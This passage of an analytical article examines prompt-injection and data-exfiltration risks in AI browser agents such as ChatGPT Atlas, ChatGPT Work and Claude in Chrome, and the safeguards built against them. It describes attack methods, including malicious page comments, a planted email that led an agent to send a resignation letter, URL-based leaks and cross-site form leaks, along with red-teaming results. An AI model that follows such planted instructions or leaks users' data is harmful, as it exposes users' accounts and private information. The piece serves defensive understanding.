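- "Auto approve" has ChatGPT review the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe.
- "Always allow" opens every website without asking. OpenAI advises against it.

Users can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting. Even on an allowed site, OpenAI requires the agent to get a second approval before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. On a restaurant's website, for example, the agent can read the menu and fill in the booking form, but it should ask again before it confirms the booking.

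In the dinner example, the default setting would have required an agent misled by the malicious comment to get approval before opening the attacker's website. The user might then have noticed that the address had nothing to do with restaurants. But comparing ten restaurants could require ten approvals, which gives users a reason to choose "Auto approve", and the protection then depends on a model's assessment of the address.

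These settings apply to the cloud browser, but Work can also reach the internet through its environment for running code. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that this environment could connect to other sites and services, apparently without restriction by default. Users can limit it to a list of approved domains. In July 2025, OpenAI had restricted the equivalent tool, ChatGPT agent's terminal, to downloading images and selected datasets. Work can therefore install software and query online services that the terminal could not reach, but data may leak through the code environment even if the user carefully approves each website in the browser.

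Willison also found that Work keeps files between sessions. Each session has its own folder, but later sessions can open earlier folders, and he had accumulated 171 folders. Files can therefore preserve private data, or text from a hostile page, without the product's memory feature. A user who wants each task to start fresh would have to consider these files as well as memory and cookies.

To prevent the unauthorised sharing of sensitive information, OpenAI added auto-review, in which one of its most advanced models examines important actions involving connected tools before they happen. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Willison's biggest open question about Work was safety, because OpenAI had not explained how Work sessions defend against prompt injection. Because there are fewer fixed limits on the network, more depends on checks like auto-review.

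### What changes when the user can leave

Watch mode required the user to be present while the agent worked on email and banking sites. The cloud browser has no such requirement and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Otherwise it keeps working, even if the user closes her computer or turns off her phone.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it expected to relax supervision over time. It wrote that it might revisit watch mode as other safeguards developed, and that it would keep adjusting how much oversight the product required. Constant watching already fitted poorly with the agent's other features, which notified users on their phones when it finished and let them schedule tasks to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. A weekly task that involved a webmail site would presumably have stopped until someone came to watch.

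A user who is away mainly loses the chance to catch actions the agent takes without asking. Someone watching might see it delete the wrong emails after failing to ask for confirmation, or search for bank statements while booking a restaurant. The search would not normally trigger a confirmation request, because searching a mailbox does not commit the user to anything. An absent user depends on automated checks to stop such actions and may learn of them only from the result.

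How much protection this change removes depends on how closely people watched, which watch mode could not check. A request to approve a specific payment at least draws the user's attention when it matters. Watch mode offered broader protection to patient, attentive users, but losing it may make little difference to those who kept the window open and paid little attention, and it frees their time.

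Requests also have to explain more when the user has been away. If she didn't watch the agent choose a flight and gets the request on her phone two hours later, it needs to show her the dates, the price and the passenger's name. In July 2026, OpenAI told users to check details such as the website, the recipient, the item or reservation, and any price or account change before approving.

### Stricter rules for site tools

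OpenAI set more detailed confirmation rules for site tools, which it introduced on 31 August 2026. A site tool is a function, such as updating a shopping cart, that a website offers to agents. The agent can call it with the necessary information without clicking through the page. Site tools use WebMCP, a proposed web standard, and work only in the built-in browser of ChatGPT's desktop app.

Site tools create a new route for private data. A user can see which details a web form asks for and watch the agent fill it in, but a tool call sends the information in one step. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* warns that a tool may also offer functions that do not otherwise appear on the page, with new risks of prompt injection and data exfiltration.

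As in OpenAI's guide for developers, ChatGPT must state what sensitive information it will share, where the information will go and why. It must ask immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Suppose a user allows a restaurant's website and asks for a table for six. If the restaurant's booking tool requests her phone number and the number counts as sensitive, ChatGPT must still ask before sharing it.

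OpenAI's rules also bar websites and tools from authorising the sharing of information, or any other sensitive action, on the user's behalf. If a booking tool states that the customer has agreed to share her contacts, for example, ChatGPT can't treat that statement as her permission. If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT must ask the user to verify the request. Before every call, it also reviews the tool and the data the tool would receive.

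OpenAI has not published test results showing how reliably ChatGPT follows the rules for site tools, and a model still has to recognise which information is sensitive.

### Fewer requests for connected apps

OpenAI has let users reduce the number of confirmation requests for connected apps. In June 2026, it let them choose to be asked every time, before any change, or only before important changes. In September, it made "Allow low-risk actions" the default for new connections to health data, unless the user had chosen another app setting. ChatGPT could then read connected health records when it considered them relevant, but it still had to ask before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to a running partner. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to allow access without being asked each time.

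That figure shows what most users preferred, though not whether they had thought about the risk. Reading health records does not change anything outside the conversation, so it looks harmless by the standard OpenAI used for Operator. But it puts sensitive data in the conversation, so an attacker no longer has to get the agent to fetch it.

Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to set Work to respond whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Anyone who knows the subscriber's address can then start a run of the agent and supply the first text it reads. Actions that need approval wait for the user, so a stranger's email should not be enough to complete a purchase, but the agent may read the message and begin work long before the user sees it.

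On 29 September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. Each dot has its own cloud computer, and the user decides which apps it can reach and what it may do on its own. Dots combine these connected apps with memory, which carries over between the ChatGPT app and text messages. In July 2025, OpenAI had kept ChatGPT's memory away from its agent because a hostile page might extract information.

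Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* records a further change on 2 December 2026, when OpenAI let dots sign in to supported websites with the user's approval. The same update let users follow a dot's work on its cloud computer but, unlike watch mode, did not require them to supervise it.

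## ChatGPT Atlas: an agent inside the user's own browser

ChatGPT agent ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers and could not access a user's accounts until the user signed in there. With Atlas, OpenAI moved the agent into the user's own browser, where they read email, shopped and banked. New users could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Atlas launched on the Mac and was open to free users, but its agent mode was available only in preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

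In a remote browser, the agent gained access to one account at a time, usually because a task required it, but in Atlas it could use every site where the user was signed in, including sites unrelated to the task. For the group dinner, it could open her calendar and mailbox without a connector or a new login. A malicious comment on a restaurant page could also direct it to her bank. In January 2026, OpenAI let users import cookies from Chrome, so a new user might be signed in to her accounts on the first day.

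The agent also got around the same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995. The policy stops code on one website from reading another website's data, so a hostile page in one tab cannot see a bank account open in the next. It does not stop a person from copying text between tabs, and the agent used the same clicks and keystrokes as a person. Srini Devadas, a professor at MIT, said in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful, so tricking it amounts to tricking the user.

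### Fixed limits and optional controls

OpenAI put some actions out of the agent's reach altogether. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list what agent mode could not do at launch:

- run code in the browser, download files or install extensions
- access other apps on the computer or its file system
- use saved passwords or autofill data
- read or write ChatGPT memories

These limits protected the computer better than they protected the user's accounts. A hostile page could not make the agent download malware or fetch a tax return from the hard drive. But the agent did not need a saved password for a site where the user was already signed in, and it could still open a tax return attached to an email.

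Atlas also left the pages the agent visited out of the user's browsing history. This kept the history tidy, but the user couldn't use it to check where the agent had been.

A week after launch, OpenAI added another fixed limit by giving the agent a clipboard separate from the user's. Nolan had reported a demonstration in which a web page left a malicious link on the user's clipboard while the agent worked, so that the user might paste it later. OpenAI did not say whether the demonstration prompted the change.

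The most powerful optional control was logged-out mode, in which the agent started without the user's existing cookies and could sign in to an account only with her specific approval. The agent therefore had no access to most of the private data an attacker could want. The mode suited tasks such as comparing hotels but was less useful for the group dinner, which required the calendar and the mailbox.

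Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommended logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called logged-out mode "very smart" but objected that having to choose between the modes unfairly burdened almost all users with security decisions. Users had to judge the risk before the task began, without knowing which pages the agent would open.

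Users could set page visibility separately for each website. Sites were visible by default, and OpenAI suggested hiding those that handled financial or medical data. ChatGPT could not read pages on a hidden site or form memories from them. OpenAI described the setting as one for on-page assistance, so it is unclear how far the setting restricted agent mode.

Atlas also kept watch mode, which was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user moved away from the tab. The day after launch, Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and the agent kept navigating on both after he switched to another application. This was one quick trial, and OpenAI had promised a pause only when the user left the tab. But a user who has switched applications is probably not watching, and OpenAI's own example of a sensitive site was a bank.

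OpenAI also trained the agent to ask before "many important actions". At launch, it published no new figure for confirmation recall and referred readers to the system card for ChatGPT agent, where recall was 91%. Users could later add their own approval checkpoints in the agent mode settings, but these were written instructions that worked only if the model followed them.

### Two kinds of memory

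ChatGPT memories hold preferences and other details from the user's conversations. With Atlas, OpenAI introduced browser memories, which recorded facts and interests from the pages she visited. Users controlled the two separately, and OpenAI set different rules for the agent:

| | ChatGPT memories | Browser memories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats in Atlas at launch | Built in | Optional |
| Agent mode at launch | Closed to reading and writing | No rule stated |
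| Agent mode in the 2026 help page | Not mentioned | Available if the user had enabled them |

OpenAI's 2026 page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that the agent could use browser memories to learn about sites the user had visited. This is consistent with the launch rule, which concerned ChatGPT memories. The agent may already have had this ability at launch, when OpenAI advertised that it worked with "your browsing context".

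Even so, Atlas carried the same risk of data theft that had led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT agent without memory. Browser memories probably added only a modest risk for a user who ran the agent logged in to her mailbox, because the mailbox held more sensitive material. In logged-out mode, those memories could have been the most private information the agent had.

OpenAI tried to limit what these memories contained. According to its *ChatGPT Atlas* privacy guide, OpenAI's servers summarised each page, deleted the page contents straight afterwards and deleted the summaries within seven days. Filters were meant to remove bank account numbers, passwords, addresses, medical records and similar data before the summaries became memories. Users with macOS 26 could have pages summarised on their own computers instead.

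The guide's examples of memories are a planned trip to Big Sur and a habit of shopping for tea. A filter designed for medical records might not catch a less obvious pattern, such as repeated visits to pages about divorce.

OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether browser memories were on by default. According to the privacy guide, users could opt in during setup or in the settings, but *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas* describes memories as "turned on by default for new users". Both would be true if the setup screen showed the option already switched on. The default determines whether someone who clicked through setup without reading it had memories turned on.

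From December 2025, a user could also save web text to ChatGPT's memories by selecting it on a page and asking ChatGPT to remember it. This was safer than letting an agent decide what to save, because the user chose the text. Researchers at the University of Washington found that some browser agents mixed information from different websites, probably while condensing their memories. Such mixing could make a planted memory more dangerous, because the memory might no longer show that the text came from a stranger.

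### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it looked for attacks on Atlas before outsiders found them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, to train a language model to play the attacker. The attacker proposed a prompt injection, and a simulator showed how the browser agent would respond. The attacker then received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and revised its attempt, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker had an advantage over them.

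OpenAI reported that the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI also saw attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

In the test OpenAI published, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this task, the agent read the email, followed its instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and never wrote the out-of-office reply.

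OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation before certain actions, including sending an email. OpenAI did not say whether the agent asked in this test. If it did not, one injection defeated both the model's resistance to planted instructions and its training to ask for confirmation.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks it had found, released it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It did not publish attack success rates before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

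OpenAI called prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved. It intended this work to find weaknesses before attackers did and to make attacks harder to carry out. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) had reported that the company had not yet seen attackers make significant use of the technique. Willison liked OpenAI's ability to monitor all its users for new attack patterns because it could shorten the life of a successful attack, although it would not protect the first people to encounter one.

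OpenAI also repeated its advice against vague requests about email. Two months later, it made the agent more persistent at tedious work, citing the example of going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. Listing action items is much safer than carrying them out, but a more persistent agent reads more text from strangers.

### Data that crossed between websites

University of Washington researchers studied seven browser agents, including Atlas, and presented their results in April 2026. In Atlas, they got one website to take information from another, which the same-origin policy would normally prevent. Products that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and the least risky product was also the most limited. The university reported that OpenAI declined the findings.

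*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such leaks occurred. In each run, the agent first did a task that involved private data on one page, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then did an ordinary task on a page from another website, where the researchers had planted instructions. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

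Their results for Atlas, which ran on GPT-5.5, add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs, or 66%. The type of page made a large difference:

| Page with planted instructions | Leaks in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Google Forms | 29 |
| Reddit | 20 |
| X | 19 |
| Discord | 19 |
| GitHub | 12 |

The gap may arise partly because an attacker can write an entire form but can only add posts and comments on GitHub. The user has also asked the agent to fill in the form, so an extra field may not look suspicious.

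The pages were synthetic, and the researchers chose their attacks to cause leaks, so 66% is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary browsing. They also recorded only what the agent wrote, which does not show whether an attentive user would have stopped it. But the result makes it hard to believe that OpenAI's December update had made Atlas robust. The researchers wrote the Atlas attacks by hand, and the automatically refined attacks they used on other browsers caused more leaks.

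Logged-out mode would not have protected data that the agent had already read for an earlier task. Starting a new conversation before moving to an unrelated website might have protected it, because the data would presumably no longer be in the agent's history.

Wang and colleagues also built a safeguard for BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent. It labels each piece of data with the website it came from. If the agent is about to write that data on a different website, the safeguard stops it and asks the user. In their tests, leaks fell to zero and tasks took about 2% to 6% longer.

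A software rule triggers this confirmation request, so planted text cannot make the model skip it. But the rule would also interrupt many useful tasks, because they too move data between websites. To book the dinner, the agent has to copy the date from the user's calendar to a restaurant's page, which would trigger a request even though nothing is wrong.

OpenAI did fix a different flaw that outsiders reported. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* describes a test by the security firm LayerX in which six products, including Atlas, leaked credentials. LayerX found that only OpenAI's fix worked.

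### GPT-Red and the newer models

OpenAI took automated attacks further with GPT-Red, which it announced on 15 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained this attacking model together with a group of defending models. It rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their original tasks. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned its reward by refusing to do anything.

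The published results measure several different things:

| Attacks | Model attacked | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, in scenarios it had not trained on | GPT-5.1 | 84% of scenarios |
| Human testers, in the same scenarios | GPT-5.1 | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | An older GPT-5 | More than 90% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | GPT-5.6 | Under 23% |

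The first two rows show that tests relying on people can make a model look safer than it is. Human testers could fool the model in 13% of scenarios, but a stronger attacker succeeded in most scenarios. OpenAI's earlier figures for Operator and ChatGPT agent, which drew on attacks from testing sessions, may have understated the risk for the same reason.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the low failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this worked well. But the fall from 84% to 0.05% exaggerates the progress, because 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while 0.05% is the share of individual attempts that worked. GPT-5.6 had also trained against this attacker, although OpenAI ran the test in new environments.

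The 0.05% covers direct injections, but a browser agent mostly faces indirect ones, which reach the model through material it fetches, such as a web page. OpenAI reported more than 97% accuracy on several indirect benchmarks covering browsing and developer tools. That is a good result, but it allows for a failure rate far above 0.05%.

The figures for the strongest attacks come from The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*. The article also reported that GPT-Red was weak at long exchanges and at attacks hidden in images, and that human testers kept finding problems GPT-Red had missed. Web pages contain many images, so a browser agent that resists GPT-Red may still be vulnerable to attacks hidden in them.

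All the results in the table are for models, not for Atlas with its monitors, confirmation requests and watch mode. A complete product can also fail. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real agent and got it to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, the same day it announced Atlas's retirement, so Atlas users could have benefited from the model for a month at most.

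### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

Atlas closed on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI said it was moving the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, and that the new features built on what it had learned from Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as part of a plan to merge separate products into one desktop app and catch up with Anthropic. According to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had reportedly told staff that fragmentation was slowing the company and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

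None of these accounts gives prompt injection as a reason for the closure. OpenAI's closure notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, mentions security only as a reason for users to leave promptly, since a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates.

The desktop app that replaced Atlas gave the agent more freedom. Its built-in browser supports downloads and account logins, and ChatGPT Work can use local files and other apps on the computer with the user's permission. OpenAI had barred the Atlas agent from downloading files and from using local files or other apps, even if the user wanted it to. OpenAI also let people transfer their cookies and passwords from Atlas to the new app to keep their existing logins. The cloud browser, by contrast, keeps the agent's web sessions on a remote computer.

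On 13 August, four days after Atlas closed, OpenAI introduced Computer History for the Mac. It covers more than browser memories did, letting ChatGPT and Codex refer to the user's activity in other apps as well as on websites. It records events such as interactions with an app, but takes no screenshots and leaves out private browsing. OpenAI made it available to Pro, Business and Enterprise users and, this time, stated plainly that it was off by default.

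## OpenAI's link check and Lockdown Mode: limiting what can leave

In early 2026, OpenAI described two controls that can stop a data leak even if ChatGPT follows planted instructions despite its training to resist them. The link check tests a web address before ChatGPT loads it, and Lockdown Mode cuts ChatGPT off from most of the live internet.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the reasoning by comparing an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer also uses software to cap refunds. OpenAI had found that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resembled this kind of deception. It argued that filters for malicious text usually miss such attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported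 in 2025 tried to extract an employee's name and address from a mailbox. In tests, it worked half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

### How a web address can carry private data

Websites commonly log the full address of every page a browser requests. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the example of an address on an attacker's site that ends with a field named "data", followed by private information, which could be the user's email address or a document title. If ChatGPT loads the address, the attacker can read that information in the site's log.

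The user may see no sign of this, because ChatGPT can request an address in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link, and its written answer may contain nothing sensitive.

Useful links can reveal personal details too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT uses her home city to choose a link to a search page for London. The link saves her some typing, but opening it reveals her city to the car search service.

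OpenAI took a long time to deal with data leaks through URLs. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, the blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023 but did not explain how it decided which addresses were safe. The blog's author later found ways around the check, and also found that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and explained the rule in January 2026.

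### The public-index rule

OpenAI thought the simplest rule, letting the agent open only well-known websites, was inadequate. One reason was that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's. A strict list would also block many harmless sites, and OpenAI worried that frequent false alarms would teach people to click through warnings.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. It maintains an index of addresses found by a crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has found is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. The check works as follows:

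1. ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, for example to read an article or display an image.
2. The system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it without asking.
4. If it is not, ChatGPT either tries a different website or shows the user a warning before opening the link.

Applied to a few addresses, the rule gives these results:

| Address | In the index? | Result |
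|---|---|---|
| A newspaper article that has been public for months | Very likely | Loads automatically |
| A stranger's website, with the user's email address at the end | Almost certainly not | ChatGPT avoids it or warns the user |
| A well-known website, with the user's email address at the end | Almost certainly not | ChatGPT avoids it or warns the user |
| An article published a minute ago | Perhaps not yet | May get the same treatment, although it is harmless |

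The third row shows the link check's advantage over a list of trusted sites. The address fails the check despite the site's good reputation, because the crawler has never seen that address with this user's email in it.

The index has to be independent of users for this to work. If OpenAI had built it from the addresses people visited, it might contain private ones, such as a secret link to a shared document.

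The warning says that the link is unverified and may include information from the user's conversation. It shows the address and lets her copy or open it. In the restaurant example, an agent misled by the malicious comment might try to put the password reset code in an address on the hostile website, and the user would have a chance to spot the code before it was sent. The warning is more informative than a general request to continue, though she could still open the link without reading the warning.

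The rule produces false alarms because an address can be new to the index without containing anything private. Many useful pages have addresses that a website generates for one search, such as a list of free tables for six on a particular evening. OpenAI has not stated how many harmless addresses its index misses, but even a small share could matter in a long task. If the index contained 99% of the addresses an agent needed, and the agent opened 30 of them, the chance of meeting at least one unverified address would be

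1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%,

assuming that the gaps were independent. With 95% coverage, it would be about 79%. Not every gap would interrupt the user, because ChatGPT can look for another source first. But the agent might then pass over a small restaurant because its booking page was missing from the index.

### What the link check leaves open

OpenAI designed the check to stop the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a link's address. A page that passes can still contain false information, attempts to deceive the user or planted instructions.

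Data can also leave after the page has loaded. OpenAI applied the check to navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, but the leaks that Wang and colleagues measured there happened when the agent wrote private data into forms and posts. The check would not stop such a leak if the form's address was public. It also would not have stopped the resignation letter that the agent sent from the user's mailbox in OpenAI's test of Atlas.

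OpenAI has similar controls on some other routes by which data could leave. Small programs that ChatGPT creates in Canvas, its workspace for writing and code, run in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the system. If a program tries to communicate unexpectedly, the sandbox is supposed to detect this and ask the user for consent.

OpenAI also published a technical paper on the link check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. According to the blog Embrace The Red, the paper acknowledges that an attacker can still get small amounts of information past the check. A few characters would reveal little of a long document, but they could be enough to reveal a short code. The blog's author nevertheless called the check a significant improvement. He also warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about it and leave it out of a new feature, a problem he had often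 seen in his own security work.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the blog's account of the paper gives figures for how many leaks the check prevents or how often it interrupts harmless browsing. OpenAI wrote that most of the attacks it knew of failed because the model refused, and that the check was needed only in "rare cases". This suggests that users seldom see the warning because of an attack, but it does not show how well the check works against attacks OpenAI has not discovered.

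Soon afterwards, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Check Point had found one such attack, which could send messages and uploaded files out of ChatGPT without the user's knowledge. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. The link check evidently gave no warning, since the user would not have known about the leak.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

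Lockdown Mode applies a simpler rule by blocking most live connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it on 13 February as an optional setting for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives at prominent organisations. OpenAI considered it unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it only on plans for organisations, including businesses and schools, then extended it to personal accounts, including free ones, in June.

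Under the link check, ChatGPT can still contact a website if the address is in the index. In Lockdown Mode, it reads OpenAI's stored copies of pages, and browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This should also stop the small leaks to an attacker's website that can get past the link check.

OpenAI lists the effects on its current help page:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
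| Web browsing | Stored copies only, so results may be out of date or missing |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in regular answers or fetch them from the web, but users can upload and generate them |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis but can work on files the user uploads |
| Canvas | Users cannot let its code access the network |
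| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing | Unchanged |

In Canvas, the user can normally let a program connect to the internet, and a deceptive program might persuade her to do so. Lockdown Mode removes that option, so unlike a confirmation request, it doesn't depend on her judgement.

Planted instructions can still reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file. If a freelancer uploads a client's contract that contains hidden instructions, ChatGPT might follow them and report the wrong payment terms. Lockdown Mode should stop ChatGPT from sending the contract to a stranger, but the freelancer could still lose money by relying on the answer.

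### Memory, exceptions and apps

Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so ChatGPT can still use its memories of the user, which ChatGPT agent could not do at launch. The mode protects the user by blocking the ways data could leave.

That protection ends if the user turns the mode off, which she can do for a single chat. Her memories may then be available in a conversation with live web access. A memory planted during a locked chat could also carry over into the unlocked one. This second risk is inferred from the settings, not drawn from a reported attack. Users who want to rule it out can turn memory off separately.

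The option to unlock one chat makes the setting more practical, because a user can plan a trip while keeping her other conversations protected. But she is most likely to unlock chats that need live websites and connected accounts, and those chats also have the greatest risk of a leak.

Apps also leave some risk. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks many app functions and disables certain services, including ChatGPT's shopping agents and its Finances feature. In workplaces, administrators choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI advises them to consider who could see the result of each action. It recommends against using untrusted apps at all, and against letting ChatGPT make changes in a trusted app if an attacker might see them, such as edits to a document that outsiders can open.

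Reading from a trusted app is safer because it does not change anything an outsider might see, but it still gives the model private data that could leak by another route. Two people using Lockdown Mode may therefore have quite different protection, depending on which apps their administrators allow.

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so it does not cover all of OpenAI's products. The help page still lists agent mode, which OpenAI has replaced, and does not explain how the setting applies to ChatGPT Work.

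### How well Lockdown Mode has held

Willison (2026) thought the design looked "really good" because its limits follow fixed rules and do not rely on an AI system that an attacker might fool. He also reasoned that if users need a special mode for strong protection, ChatGPT's default settings presumably do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

Fixed rules can still fail if the software around them has a flaw. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a second leak, this time with Lockdown Mode on. Chat data could leave the desktop app without the user clicking anything, and the flaw could also have exposed users to phishing and malware. OpenAI fixed it on 18 September 2026, about seven weeks before the article appeared.

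The weakness was in another feature of the application, not in the model. Lockdown Mode's limits on network requests were sound in principle, but they did not cover every way data could leave. OpenAI warns of this kind of failure on its help page, which lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

The discovery somewhat weakens the case for Lockdown Mode, but such a flaw is easier to fix than a model's tendency to be misled by deceptive emails. Once researchers find a gap in the software, OpenAI can close it for everyone, something it does not expect to achieve for prompt injection. Each new feature may open another gap, so the fixed rules need continued testing.

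There is little public evidence beyond these individual cases. OpenAI's announcement and help page for Lockdown Mode do not give an attack success rate. A useful test would compare the number of leaks from the same attacks with the setting on and off, and record how many ordinary tasks users could still complete. OpenAI also has not reported how many people have turned the setting on or how often they switch it off for a chat, so it is hard to tell whether the people most at risk are using it.

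### The cost of removing the agent

For the group dinner, a user in Lockdown Mode could ask ChatGPT to suggest restaurants based on stored pages. ChatGPT could not make bookings, so there would be no risk of it booking the wrong evening, but she would have to book the table herself and probably look through her own calendar and emails too.

Losing these features matters a lot to someone who pays for ChatGPT mainly to have it run errands. It matters much less to a lawyer or journalist who mostly uses it to analyse confidential documents, since file uploads still work. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey, quoted by Willison, similarly said that the setting is "not meant for everyone", but that the loss of features is worthwhile for people at higher risk.

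Lockdown Mode gives data far fewer ways to leave a chatbot, but it does little to make an agent safer while it works. A less drastic approach is to limit which websites an agent can use for a given task, as Google does with Gemini in Chrome.

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels on the same day as Lockdown Mode, for people who keep using the riskier features. The labels mark certain network features in its products that carry risks the industry has not fully addressed, most often prompt injection. In Codex, for example, the label appears next to an explanation of the risks on the screen where a developer can give the agent internet access. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use, but has not published a threshold.

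The labels inform users but do not block anything or indicate how likely a leak is. According to *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI offers the labelled features as optional early access, outside its standard warranties, and users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risks.

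## Claude in Chrome: from manual approval to automatic screening

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude models read pages, click and type in the user's own Chrome browser. Like the agent in Atlas, it can use accounts the user is already signed in to. Anthropic began with 1,000 testers in August 2025 and relied heavily on them to approve Claude's actions. About a year later, the extension was open to every paying customer, and its new side panel used a classifier to check Claude's actions by default.

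### The August 2025 pilot

Anthropic recruited the testers through a waiting list for subscribers to its Max plan. According to *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), the company wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It advised them to start with trusted sites and to keep the extension away from financial, legal and medical information.

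Testers decided which websites Claude could use and could withdraw permission at any time. Even on permitted sites, Claude was supposed to ask before high-risk actions such as publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated material.

For the group dinner, a tester could give Claude access to her calendar, mailbox and a few restaurant sites. Claude should then ask before giving a restaurant her phone number. If a malicious comment directed Claude to her bank's site, the block would stop it only if that bank was on Anthropic's list. The comment could still direct Claude to her mailbox, because the task requires access to it.

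Testers could also turn on an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked largely without asking but kept certain safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

### Tests without a user

Anthropic attacked the extension with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the extension's new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The 11.2% rate was lower than the rate for Anthropic's older computer-use tool, which let Claude see the user's screen but had no browser interface.

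In one successful attack, a malicious email got Claude to delete the user's messages without asking her. With the new safeguards, Claude recognised the email as an apparent phishing attempt and did not act on it.

Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, including some hidden in parts of a page that an agent reads but a person may never see. The safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had developed safeguards with these attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would work against new attacks.

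All of these tests ran in autonomous mode, so they measured how well the model and its automatic safeguards resisted attack, not how well the default manual approvals would have protected a user.

Approvals might have made a large difference, as they did for Operator in the RedTeamCUA study, but only if users rejected harmful requests. Claude also had to recognise which actions needed approval, and Anthropic's examples of such actions did not include deleting emails. Anthropic's announcement did not report how often Claude asked for approval when it should have.

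### Willison's objection and the case for a pilot

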